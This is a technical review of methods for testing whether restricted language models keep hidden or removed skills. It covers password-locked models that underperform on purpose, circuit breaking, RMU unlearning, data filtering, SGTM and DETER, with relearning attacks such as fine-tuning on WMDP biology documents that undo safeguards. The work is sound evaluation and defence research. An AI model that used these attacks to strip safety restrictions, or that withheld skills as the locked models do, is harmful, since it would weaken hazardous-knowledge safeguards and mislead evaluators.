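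| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made opening for the reply | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Random noise added to the weights | 16 ± 3 | 16 ± 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning with an adapter | 39 ± 12 | 21 ± 11 | 55 ± 5 | 34 ± 11 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28 ± 17 | 18 ± 4 | 58 ± 2 | 29 ± 11 |
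| Training a few selected attention heads | 52 ± 1 | 52 ± 2 | 57 ± 3 | 39 ± 6 |

On the password-locked models, both prompting methods beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin. This is consistent with the earlier results, because Niyigaba and colleagues' standard was four demonstrations, and Greenblatt and colleagues had found that multiple-choice questions need hundreds. Four answer letters carry at most 8 bits of information. The last row shows that the same few demonstrations can recover more of the skill if training changes only a few parts of the network. For these parts, Niyigaba and colleagues selected the attention heads whose links to related heads weakened most when the model hid its skill.

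Skills are also harder to recover from some circuit-broken models than from others. Fine-tuning all the weights worked well on one of the two circuit-broken models in the table, but fine-tuning recovered at most 19 percent of the gap on a circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built. A tester should therefore try a method on more than one circuit-broken model before relying on it.

### Designing a small set of demonstrations

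Suppose a tester wants to know whether a car dealer's restricted model can still program. The tester can reasonably start by training it on one complete, correct program, then try sets of 4, 16, 64 and 256. If the task has one-letter answers, the tester should expect to need the larger sets, or ask for written solutions instead. The tester can use automatic tests to confirm that every demonstration is correct, and should also check that the model's loss on the demonstrations falls during training, since a model that can't imitate them may never show a skill it has.

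The demonstrations should leave some topics out. For example, the tester might train the model on programs that handle text, then test it on sorting, calendars and recursion as well. Improvement on all of these after four examples would be much better evidence that the model could already program than improvement on the text problems alone, which could be imitation. For a narrow restriction like Oak's, the tester also needs demonstrations from the restricted task itself, because those from neighbouring tasks may have no effect on the restriction.

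The prompting control that uses solved problems from another subject can be adapted for training. The model could be trained on geography answers laid out like the programs, for example. If it then writes correct programs, it could already program before this training. Failure isn't evidence against a hidden skill, though, because Taylor and colleagues' locked models also stayed locked after training that only discouraged refusals.

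Training a locked model on bad answers can also partly unlock it. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their locked models on answers from the same weak model they had used to build the lock, and scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, most clearly after unusually long training. The tester can measure this effect by training the restricted model on its own failed programs. The tester should also train the unrestricted twin on the good demonstrations. If the twin gains as much as the restricted model, the demonstrations probably improved programming in general, which may partly explain what happened with Oak.

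One run is not enough to test training sets this small. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested models that had only been instructed to underperform. After full fine-tuning on four demonstrations, Qwen3-32B averaged 64 percent on MMLU over five trials, with a standard deviation of 19 points. On school science questions, it averaged 77 percent, with a standard deviation of 32 points. Some runs must have restored nearly all of the withheld skill and others very little. The spread shrank with 8 and 16 demonstrations.

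The tester should therefore draw several random training sets at each small size, vary the training seed, and report every run. If the developer claims that the skill is gone, one run that restores it on new problems is enough to refute the claim. The average across runs is more useful for estimating how easily an ordinary customer would restore the skill.

Choosing the best result can also create a false gain. Taylor and colleagues saved the model after each pass through the demonstration and kept the version that improved most on the evaluation. If a model gets half of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Picking the best of ten equally good versions would add about 8 points by luck if their errors were independent. Successive versions of one model resemble each other, so the gain would be smaller. A tester can avoid this problem by choosing the version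 on one set of problems and reporting its score on another.

### Do artificial locks open too easily?

A password lock is a simple rule that researchers add on purpose, usually with brief fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a restriction that arose differently might depend on context in more complicated ways. Before locking most of their strong models, they had also trained them to do the task well, which may have made the hidden skill unusually easy to recover. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about their own success with single demonstrations.

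Greenblatt and colleagues tested part of this objection with small models of 18 million parameters that apply chains of simple functions to numbers. Some models learned the task first and were locked later by fine-tuning, while others learned the task and the lock together from the start. The models locked from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock. That was still a small amount of data, and the result comes from a toy task.

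Some evidence also comes from behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, which was already known to express emotional distress in some circumstances. Training 5 percent of an adapter's parameters brought this out about as strongly as training all of them. The model needed at least 25 percent to learn to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence. Because expressing distress is a tendency rather than a skill like programming, the comparison only suggests that existing abilities that were never artificially locked can also be brought out with little training.

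How the developer created the restriction also matters. Le and colleagues found that models told to underperform, models fine-tuned to do so, and models that learned it through rewards each withheld their knowledge along a different direction in their activations. A direction taken from a model told to underperform recovered almost none of the withheld knowledge in a fine-tuned one. A good positive control should therefore copy the restriction under test as closely as possible. The control for the car dealer's model should start from the same base model and be trained to refuse programming requests unless the password is present, rather than to write bad programs.

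The control is most useful when a method fails on it. If 16 demonstrations can't restore programming skill that the control is known to have, their failure on another model can't show that the skill is gone. Suppose instead that the method unlocks the control in 60 percent of runs. If the restricted model had a lock that was equally easy to open, five independent runs would all fail only about 1 percent of the time. Five failures would then be good evidence against a lock of that kind, but a stronger lock could still be hiding the skill.

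## How much training restores a skill that was removed or never taught?

If a few hundred demonstrations leave a restricted model as weak as before, the tester can continue training and record how much target-domain text the model needs to match its unrestricted counterpart. Researchers have measured this amount for unlearning, data filtering, confinement to removable weights, and suppression during pretraining. Their figures range from about 100,000 tokens to more than 90 million. Much of that range comes from differences in measurement, so a report should give the model size and stopping point with each figure.

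### Undoing RMU

RMU edits a model that has already been trained. At a layer near the middle of the network, it pushes the activations for target-domain text toward a random vector, so later layers receive noise instead of a useful representation. A second part of the objective keeps the activations for retained text close to those of the original model. In Shilov and colleagues' version, 250 training steps changed parts of three of the network's 16 layers. The other 13 layers kept anything they had stored about the subject, so further training may only have to restore access to it.

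Rathi and Radford compared RMU with filtering on models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They applied RMU with medical articles from PubMed as the target text and books from Project Gutenberg as the retained text. They then fine-tuned the RMU models and the filtered models on PubMed articles until each reached the unfiltered model's loss on medical text. For each model they chose the learning rate that got there in the fewest steps, so that no restriction would look durable merely because the training suited it badly. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models needed more text than the RMU model by these factors:

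- 1.5 for document filtering
- 3 for token filtering that leaves medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them
- 13 for token filtering that replaces medical tokens with a blank.

The RMU model started with a much higher medical loss than any of the filtered models, but its loss dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while theirs fell gradually. A tester who looked only at the loss before fine-tuning would have ranked the restrictions in the wrong order.

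The factor of 1.5 is surprisingly small if RMU only hides medical knowledge and document filtering prevents the model from learning it. But document filtering leaves many medical fragments in other documents, so the filtered model may still have learned some medicine. The model trained with blanks is closer to one that was never taught medicine, although some of the extra training it needs may go toward getting used to medical sentences without blanks. The RMU model's head start is a factor of 1.5 over the filtered model and 13 over the model trained with blanks.

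Rathi and Radford also express the filters' effect in pretraining compute. With blanks, the largest model's medical loss matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The first figure seems to be an extrapolation. If training text grew in proportion to model size, the largest model took only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest, so no unfiltered model in the series was small enough to check that figure. By this measure, the model trained with blanks was more than 200 times further behind than the document-filtered one, but it needed only about nine times as much fine-tuning text to catch up.

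Larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their pretraining compute under every restriction, and this proportion fell fastest with size for RMU. A comparison on small models would therefore make RMU look closer to filtering than it is on large ones.

### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

If unlearning leaves the knowledge in the weights, a developer can try to keep the model's behaviour and discard its weights. Distillation does this by training a new model (the student) to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing model (the teacher). In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use an unlearned model as the teacher and train the student from scratch. The student learns from the teacher's outputs, so it has no direct access to facts that are stored in the teacher's weights but never appear in those outputs.

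According to Rathi and Radford, the student can match a model trained only on harmless data. It would then need about as much training to relearn the skill as a filtered model, but the method requires training a second model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the experiments covered models of up to 500 million parameters and at most 500 steps of fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the result holds for a larger student or longer fine-tuning. The result also depends on the teacher's outputs, because the student can learn from any traces of the target domain left in them.

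### Ten thousand steps against filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues ran a much longer test on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strong filter removed every document with at least two hits on the keyword list, about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. A second model had the same pretraining filter, but a classifier restored some of the flagged documents for the final stage of training. For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to an unfiltered model, with and without an additional kind of adversarial training.

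O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the WMDP benchmark's collection of 24,453 biology documents, which is available only to users who register for access. They trained each model in four separate runs, two that changed all the weights and two that trained an adapter. Each run went through the collection twice, for 305 million tokens and up to 10,000 steps. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the circuit-broken ones.

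The attack lasted 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, and ended once each model had trained on the text twice. These figures don't measure how much training is needed to restore the knowledge.

The attack also took little compute, about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 305 million tokens is not very much and that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training text to be harder to obtain than compute, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That barrier depends on the subject, and it wouldn't stop someone from training Python into a model that lacks it, because Python text is free.

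They then repeated the fine-tuning with WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in place of the biology documents. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' biology scores didn't change. If WikiText had taught the biology in the questions, the filtered models should have improved too. The circuit-broken model must therefore have recovered knowledge it already had, much as the RMU model did after training on five samples from the retained domain.

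Filtering was less effective against attacks on the activations. O'Brien and colleagues searched for changes to the activations at several layers that made a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes to other questions. Scores rose surprisingly far on four-option questions but not when the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The researchers suspect that the search found general tricks for multiple-choice tests rather than a way to recover biology knowledge. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted these attacks better than models with filtering alone, and also held up better when the prompt contained 16 solved questions.

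Reference text in the prompt is harder to defend against. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone who could see the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract, because they could read the facts they had never learned. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, even though the prompt contained the answer.

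No model withstood fine-tuning and reference text together, probably because each defence covered only one of the two attacks. Fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, and the reference abstract supplied the facts that filtering had kept out. A developer who tests the attacks separately could therefore wrongly conclude that a model withstands both together. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model offers limited extra help in such cases, because a person who can find the abstract can read it without a model.

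### Confining a subject to removable weights

Filtering depends on finding the target-domain text. Shilov and colleagues designed selective gradient masking (SGTM) for cases where some of that text goes unrecognised. They steer what the model learns from labelled target-domain text into a small part of the network, then set that part to zero after training.

SGTM builds on the gradient routing of Cloud and colleagues, who tested one of their models by retraining it on two examples. Such a test can show that a skill was only weakly suppressed, but it reveals little about how much training a model needs to learn a subject. Cloud and colleagues block the training signal as it passes back through the activations, which distorts the updates to the weights that are supposed to learn and still lets some target-domain learning into weights that are kept. SGTM largely avoids both problems by discarding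 the unwanted weight updates instead.

For the relearning test, Shilov and colleagues trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using Wikipedia's own topic labels. A weak filter dropped the biology articles. A strict filter also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They applied RMU to the unfiltered model. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on equal parts biology and other articles, until its biology loss reached the unfiltered model's level:

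- RMU took 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens.
- The weak filter took 325 steps, or 85 million.
- The strict filter and SGTM each took 350 steps, or 92 million.

Shilov and colleagues conclude that SGTM takes seven times as much retraining to undo as RMU. The gap between SGTM and the weak filter is too small to mean much. All the step counts are multiples of 25, so if that was the interval between measurements, they are only one measurement apart. A comparison with filtered models of equal general ability gave a similar result. SGTM's loss fell faster than the weak filter's at first and then followed the same path, which suggests that SGTM had removed some of the biology knowledge only superficially.

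These amounts of retraining are large for models of this size. Biology made up 3.7 percent of the training text, or about 137 million tokens. The filtered models and the SGTM model needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the unfiltered model was trained on in all of pretraining, as we would expect if they had to learn the subject. The RMU model needed 13 million tokens, less than a tenth of the original amount.

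SGTM's main claim concerns text that the labels miss, and Shilov and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call leakage:

leakage = target-domain tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss / unlabelled target-domain tokens that the SGTM model read

In one run with small models trained on English and Spanish stories, Spanish was the skill to be removed, and 20 percent of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. After the removable part of the model was deleted, its loss on Spanish equalled that of an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. Leakage, the ratio of those two token counts, was therefore about 0.7 percent. For a data filter, leakage is 100 percent by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

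In the largest story model, with 64 million parameters, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent even when up to 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had 8 million parameters. Unlabelled Spanish text produced its strongest updates in the removable part, which explains how the method can work without labels.

Leakage is measured from the loss before fine-tuning, so it has the same weakness as RMU's high starting loss. Shilov and colleagues also left out the correction to output probabilities that they use elsewhere, so the leakage may look smaller than it is. The Wikipedia result is better evidence that the method removes knowledge, because it persists after retraining.

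### Pushing against a subject throughout pretraining

A developer can still use the text a filter removes to train the model against the subject. O'Brien and colleagues tried a version of this with the false biology documents described earlier, but it slowed relearning only slightly. Glarou and Jaggi had more success with DETER, which combines document filtering with their occasional training steps that raise the loss on medical text. They take one of these steps after every 50 ordinary ones, adding about 2 percent to the compute.

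Like Rathi and Radford, they fine-tuned each model on PubMed articles, using the learning rate that worked best for it, and stopped when its PubMed loss reached the unfiltered model's. The table shows how many millions of tokens this took, averaged over three fine-tuning runs.

| Restriction | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1.03 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
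| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest model size, undoing DETER took about 20 times as much text as undoing document filtering, and DETER's advantage grew with every increase in size. The last increase in that advantage is less certain than the earlier ones because the settings for DETER and token filtering changed at 1.03 billion parameters.

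RMU was harder to undo than document filtering here, but easier in the other two comparisons. The difference comes from the starting model, because Shilov and colleagues applied RMU to a model that had learned biology, whereas Glarou and Jaggi applied it to one trained without most of the medical text. Once fine-tuning had undone RMU, Glarou and Jaggi's model still had as much to learn as the filtered one. This is visible in its loss curve, which falls steeply at first toward the curve for filtering alone. The figure of 0.15 million therefore measures the training needed to overcome both the filtering and RMU, so it is weak evidence about RMU by itself.

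The timing of the suppression seems to matter more than the suppression itself. At 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi also took a finished filtered model and raised its loss on the same medical documents, with a penalty to keep its other predictions stable. Retraining that model took only 1.06 times as much text as retraining a model that had only been filtered, compared with 13.5 times for DETER. The comparison is imperfect because DETER uses ordinary pretraining in place of the penalty, but it suggests that a model is harder to retrain if the suppression begins at the start of training.

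A model can need more training to recover a skill without knowing less about it. The filtered model, which is roughly a never-taught reference, needs only about 5 percent as many examples as DETER. Missing knowledge can account for no more than that 5 percent, so the other 95 percent must come from resistance to learning. Before fine-tuning, the largest DETER model's PubMed loss was 8.04 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 0.21 above for the filtered model. Much of the fine-tuning may go into undoing very bad predictions before the model can learn any medicine.

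The factor of 20 is also sensitive to small changes in the filtered model's result. Each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, so the filtered model reached parity after two or three steps and DETER after about 51. One step more or less for the filtered model would change the factor a great deal. All the models needed little data to reach parity. DETER's 2.09 million tokens equal about 350 medical articles, if each article has 6,000 tokens. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that all their models reached parity, and they present the method as a way to increase the training needed for relearning.

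### Why the token counts can't be ranked

Comparing these results side by side does not establish that filtering Wikipedia for biology is hundreds of times more durable than filtering the web for medicine, or that SGTM beats DETER by a factor of 44, though it may seem to.

| Experiment | Model size | Fine-tuning text | Stopping point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | PubMed articles | Unfiltered model's loss on medical text | Token removal takes 13 times as many tokens as RMU |
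| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Wikipedia, half of it biology | Unfiltered model's loss on biology articles | RMU 13 million, filtering 85 to 92 million, SGTM 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1.03 billion | PubMed articles | Unfiltered model's loss on PubMed | Filtering 0.10 million, DETER 2.09 million |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | WMDP biology documents | End of the attack at 305 million tokens | Filtering outlasts circuit breaking by more than ten times |

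The biggest difference between the two studies is probably how hard the unfiltered model is to match. Shilov and colleagues' unfiltered model had trained on 137 million tokens of biology articles from Wikipedia, and they tested it on more articles of the same kind, so a filtered model had to catch up with a specialist in that kind of text. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, and they tested it on PubMed. It had never trained on a collection of journal articles, so a filtered model could catch up partly by learning how such articles are written. The filtered model had only 0.21 of loss to make up, and it did so in a few steps.

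Each step of Shilov and colleagues' fine-tuning also contains about 260,000 biology tokens, more than twice as many as it took to undo the filter in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model. Shilov and colleagues therefore couldn't have shown that a skill returned after only 100,000 tokens. Their totals also leave out the other half of the training mixture. With that half included, fine-tuning the SGTM model took about 184 million tokens.

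The experiments also differ in how the learning rate was chosen. Rathi and Radford tuned it for each model, as did Glarou and Jaggi, while O'Brien and colleagues used the same rate for all their models in the attack. A restriction tested at only one rate may look stronger than it would if several were tried. Model size also complicates comparisons, since a larger model may learn more from each token but has to match a more capable unrestricted counterpart.

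Comparisons within one experiment avoid most of these problems. Rathi and Radford found that a model relearns a subject from less text if the subject was unlearned with RMU than if the model was not taught it in pretraining, and Shilov and colleagues found the same. The two studies used different subjects, corpora and model sizes, so this finding is more reliable than any single token count. Nobody has tested SGTM and DETER under the same conditions, and Glarou and Jaggi list that comparison as future work.

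### Equal loss without equal skill

In three of the four experiments, a model's loss on text determines when it counts as caught up. But a model can match the unfiltered model's loss on medical articles and still be far worse at answering medical questions. Glarou and Jaggi checked for this by measuring each model's loss on correct answers when it first reached the unfiltered model's PubMed loss. The table shows how much each model's loss on correct answers exceeded the unfiltered model's at 521 million parameters.

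| Restriction | Medical answers, before fine-tuning | Medical answers, at PubMed parity | Non-medical answers, before | Non-medical answers, at parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.37 | 1.54 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 2.64 | 2.34 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 5.35 | 1.63 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| DETER | 5.33 | 2.32 | 0.28 | 0.71 |

None of the models had caught up on the questions. An excess loss of 1.54 means that the unfiltered model gave, on a geometric average, nearly five times as much probability to each token of a correct answer. For DETER the factor was about ten. The document-filtered model got slightly worse at medical questions while its loss on medical articles fell to the unfiltered model's level. It had evidently learned what PubMed articles look like before learning much of the medicine in them.

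In contrast, fine-tuning the RMU model removed most of its excess loss on medical answers, but the loss fell only to about the level of the filtered model to which RMU had been applied. This suggests that RMU had suppressed what little medicine the filtered model knew, and that fine-tuning taught it almost nothing new.

Some of the remaining gap may come from the fine-tuning. Training on articles can make a model worse at the question format, and the rise in DETER's loss on non-medical answers from 0.28 to 0.71 suggests this happened. The unfiltered model in the comparison had no such training. A tester could measure the effect by fine-tuning the unrestricted twin on the same PubMed articles and giving both models the questions.

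The method that looks strongest can also depend on the measure. Measured by PubMed loss, undoing DETER at 1.03 billion parameters took nine times as many tokens as undoing token filtering. But when Glarou and Jaggi continued the fine-tuning to 16 million tokens, the token-filtered model's loss on medical answers ended up about the same as DETER's. Document filtering remained easier to overcome than either. These longer curves come from one fine-tuning run per model, so small differences between them mean little, but a ninefold advantage should have been visible.

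For a restricted skill, tokens to parity should therefore be counted until the model matches its twin on a task, with the loss on text as a supplement. If a model is meant to lack Python, the tester should record how much training it takes to solve as many new problems as the twin. The model could match the twin's loss on Python files much sooner, once it has learned indentation, common keywords and the usual layout of a file.

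### Teaching a pre-1931 model to repair software

Talkie-1930-coder is a programming version of talkie, the model trained on English text from before 1931. According to its model card, it was fine-tuned on 100,000 software-engineering trajectories, which are step-by-step records of work on a programming task. It then solved 20 of 446 software-repair tasks (4.48 percent).

Repairing software is much harder than writing the one-line programs that talkie produced from examples in the prompt, so even 20 successes show that a model can acquire part of a modern skill after pretraining. If each trajectory has 5,000 tokens, the full set would contain 500 million, more than O'Brien and colleagues used in their entire attack. That much training counts as teaching the model a new skill, not prompting it to use one it already had.

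The score doesn't show how much talkie's missing knowledge of computers lowered its performance. To measure that, someone would have to fine-tune the modern twin in the same way and test it on the same 446 tasks. If the twin solved 5 percent, the low score would mostly reflect the training recipe or the difficulty of the tasks. If it solved 40 percent, talkie would have closed only a small part of the gap, and the 100,000 trajectories would be a poor substitute for the code in the twin's pretraining.

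The result also doesn't show how much talkie's training on old books contributed. One way to test this is to train a network of the same design from random weights on only the trajectories. If it also solved about 20 tasks, the trajectories alone would explain the result. If it solved none, talkie's general knowledge of English probably helped talkie learn to program, and a developer who leaves code out of pretraining should expect the rest of the training text to reduce the training needed to add the skill later.

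## How do you separate the restriction from general damage to the model?

General damage can look like a successful restriction, because a damaged model fails out-of-domain tasks along with most others. It can also mislead the tester after fine-tuning. Training may repair the model's general language ability, which raises the target-domain score even if the training did nothing specific to that domain. The tester can't detect either mistake from target-domain scores alone.

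### A broken model can pass for a restricted one

*Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) reports school arithmetic scores for models trained to forget ten of the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark. After gradient ascent, which raises the loss on the target text, the model solved 0.2 percent of the problems. It solved 3.9 percent after gradient difference and 47.1 percent after RMU. Forgetting fictitious authors shouldn't affect arithmetic, so the first two methods must have damaged the model more generally. A tester who asked only about the ten authors would have rated those two methods the most successful. RMU preserved more of the model's arithmetic ability but, according to the paper, didn't remove the facts about the authors.

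A collapse like this can be permanent or easy to reverse, and the scores before fine-tuning may not show which. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied 100 removal requests in a row to a 6-billion-parameter model, covering scientific abstracts and computer code. One of their methods trains the model on random labels. They ran it at three learning rates, then fine-tuned each resulting model on the target text. The table gives percent accuracy for the lowest and highest rates.

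| Learning rate for unlearning | Target, after unlearning | Retained, after unlearning | Target, after relearning | Retained, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 80.5 | 65.3 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 2.8 |
| Original model, for comparison | 78.9 | 65.5 | – | – |

The two unlearned models looked equally damaged, but one recovered completely after training only on target text. Its retained score rose from 0.7 to 65.3 percent, so the training must have repaired the model as a whole. The rise in its target score from 0.4 to 80.5 percent is therefore poor evidence that the method had selectively impaired the target domain.

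Xu and colleagues found that adversarial prompts and solved examples failed on models in this state of collapse, because these methods change the weights little or not at all. Prompting therefore couldn't have shown that the collapse was recoverable. If a restricted model also does badly on retained subjects, a failed prompting test is almost no evidence that the skill is missing.

### Repair can pass for recovery

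The opposite mistake is harder to spot in *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025). Its model had learned a set of BBC news articles, and the unlearning method was meant to make it forget some of them. The model then also did worse on MMLU, the general exam. The researchers next fine-tuned it on general instructions and answers, which are unlikely to have covered the same news. The news scores below measure overlap with the correct text, and the MMLU scores are percentages.

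| Test | Original model | After unlearning | After general fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on the removed articles | 64.2 | 40.2 | 58.1 |
| Questions on the retained articles | 55.2 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| Continuing the removed articles word for word | 56.3 | 12.3 | 14.3 |
| MMLU | 40.0 | 33.2 | 40.8 |

The paper concludes, probably correctly, that the knowledge was still in the weights, since the instructions could hardly have taught it. But the MMLU score also returned to its original level, so at least some of the gain on the removed articles could come from a general repair of the model.

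The retained articles help separate the restriction from general damage. After the general fine-tuning, the model's score on questions about these articles rose by only 2.2 points, compared with 17.9 points on questions in the same format about the removed articles. Better question answering therefore explains little of the larger gain, most of which probably came from undoing a suppression specific to the removed articles. A model that had never seen the removed articles scored 33.1 on the questions about them. The case would be stronger if that model had also been given the general fine-tuning.

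The ability to continue the articles word for word hardly came back, so the unlearning would have looked durable if the researchers had tested only that.

### Near subjects reveal damage that far subjects miss

Testers usually check for damage with a general benchmark, but this can miss a lot of it. Glarou and Jaggi compared suppression steps that shared the optimizer's running statistics with ordinary training to steps that kept separate statistics. In their smallest models, both versions had almost exactly the unfiltered model's loss on retained web documents, so that test alone would have made both look precise. But on biology preprints, the loss rose by 0.57 with separate statistics and by 25.6 with shared ones. The second rise was more than twice the rise on the medical articles that the method was supposed to target.

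*DUSK* (2025) found a similar pattern in unlearning. Some facts in its test appear in both the documents to be removed and the documents to be kept, so unlearning should leave them intact. Most methods damaged recall of these shared facts more than recall of facts found only in the kept documents, while scores on general exams stayed relatively stable.

The questions that test retained knowledge also have to be new to the model. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), models trained to forget the Challenger disaster seemed to keep their other knowledge when the test reused questions about that knowledge from their training. A wider set of questions, ranging from topics close to the disaster to distant ones, showed that the models had also lost knowledge they should have kept. Some of these questions had the same sentence structure as the target questions but different content. If a model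 fails those, the unlearning may depend on the wording of the questions instead of their subject.

Loss on articles and loss on answers can give opposite impressions of where the damage is. Glarou and Jaggi report that, in their smallest models, document filtering raised loss on biology preprints 1.29 times as much as on medical articles. On exam questions, however, it raised loss on medical answers nearly three times as much as on biology answers. A tester should use the same kind of measure for the target domain and its neighbours, and preferably more than one kind.

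Small tests of retained skills can miss real damage because their random error is large, so finding no detectable change is reassuring only if the test could have detected a harmful one. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) divides each change in score by its standard error to judge whether an addition to an unlearning method did further harm. Every change was within 1.2 standard errors, so the paper describes the model's abilities as preserved. The largest fall was 3.7 points on HumanEval, a set of Python problems. HumanEval has only 164 problems, which made the standard error about 5.5 points, so a true fall of 14 points would also be compatible with the result.

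### Three checks on SGTM

Shilov and colleagues tested for general damage more thoroughly than most. Their method, SGTM, confines knowledge of a subject to certain weights and then deletes those weights, so it could easily leave a model that predicts text badly in general. After deletion, the model's loss on general knowledge was slightly higher than that of either model trained on filtered data.

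To measure how much SGTM raised loss, they trained four unfiltered models of different sizes and fitted a curve relating loss to training compute. SGTM's loss on culture, geography and history matched that of an unfiltered model trained with about 5 percent less compute. The equivalent reduction was 38 percent on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and 99 percent on biology, the target. A selective restriction should produce this sharp increase in damage as subjects get closer to the target. For the weak filter, which removed only biology articles, the equivalent reduction in compute was 95 percent on biology but only 7 percent on the related subjects.

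Deleting weights can push some words to extremely low probabilities, and correcting these can lower the loss without teaching the model when to use the words. If the model gives a word a probability of one in a billion, the loss on that word is 20.7. Raising the probability to one in 10,000 lowers the loss to 9.2. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) report an unlearned model whose perplexity on general web text, the exponential of its loss, rose to 2.1 billion from 7.9. Giving every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability would produce a perplexity of only 32,000. Yet fine-tuning on general web text brought the model's biology score back to its original level.

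Shilov and colleagues therefore trained a logit bias before measuring loss. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and the bias adds one fixed number to each token's score. They chose the 50,257 numbers to minimize

loss on target text + 100 × loss on retained text

The weight of 100 stops the correction from improving the loss on target text by worsening the loss on retained text. Every model, including filtered models that had never trained on the target domain, got a correction fitted on both target and retained text. Because the correction doesn't depend on context, it can make Spanish words more likely in general, but it can't teach the model Spanish grammar or undo a suppression that only takes effect in certain contexts.

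A model can have a high average loss because it predicts a few tokens very badly, even if it predicts the rest well. If 95 tokens have a loss of 3 and five have a loss of 23, the average is 4, the same as if all 100 had a loss of 4. Shilov and colleagues plotted the loss of each token in their biology test articles. SGTM had moderately raised the loss on many tokens, with no long tail of extreme values.

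The broad shift makes it unlikely that SGTM merely suppressed a few biology terms, although the logit correction applied beforehand would itself have removed some extreme values. A model that is worse at all text would also show one, so the tester needs the same plot for retained text to rule out general damage.

**Undertrained models with similar general-knowledge loss.** The third check addresses general damage directly. SGTM's model had taken 350 fine-tuning steps to relearn biology, compared with 325 for the weak filter and 350 for the strict one, but it might have been slow because it was a worse model to begin with. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the fine-tuning on versions of the filtered models saved before the end of pretraining, when their loss on general knowledge was about the same as SGTM's or slightly higher. They used step 8,500 of 9,689 for the weak filter and step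 8,000 for the strict one.

SGTM now took about as many steps as the weak filter and was ahead of the strict filter only for roughly the first 100 steps. Shilov and colleagues concede that some of the removal may have been superficial, because SGTM's biology loss at first fell faster than the weak filter's. They had reported higher biology loss for SGTM than for either filter before fine-tuning, but in this experiment it resisted relearning only about as well as leaving out the labelled biology articles did.

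The comparison supports the paper's claim that damage alone can't explain SGTM's resistance. The fully trained filtered models had better general ability than SGTM but took about as long to relearn biology, so a model can relearn it slowly without being damaged. However, stopping pretraining early is a different kind of damage from deleting weights, and a model may recover from the two at different speeds. A closer control would delete the same number of randomly chosen attention heads and hidden units from a filtered model.

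Matching also works for comparing unlearning methods. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* saves each model after every pass through the data and selects pairs with nearly equal target accuracy and comparable loss on Wikipedia text. When both models in a pair undergo the same attack, the difference in accuracy afterwards can't come from a lower starting score or much greater general damage.

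### Fine-tuning on unrelated text

Text that contains nothing about the target domain can't teach the target skill. If fine-tuning on such text raises the model's score on that skill, the training has repaired general damage, removed a shallow suppression of the skill, or made the model better at the test format.

Doshi and Stickland ran this control on two models. They trained the models to unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then fine-tuned them on general web pages from OpenWebText for 1,000 steps, although 100 were usually enough. One model, Zephyr with RMU, had hardly any general damage. Unlearning had raised its perplexity only from 7.9 to 8.5 and barely changed its MMLU score. Fine-tuning raised its biology accuracy from 14.6 to 65.7 percent, close to the original 66.3 percent. Because there was so little general damage to repair, the recovery must have come mainly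 from removing a shallow suppression.

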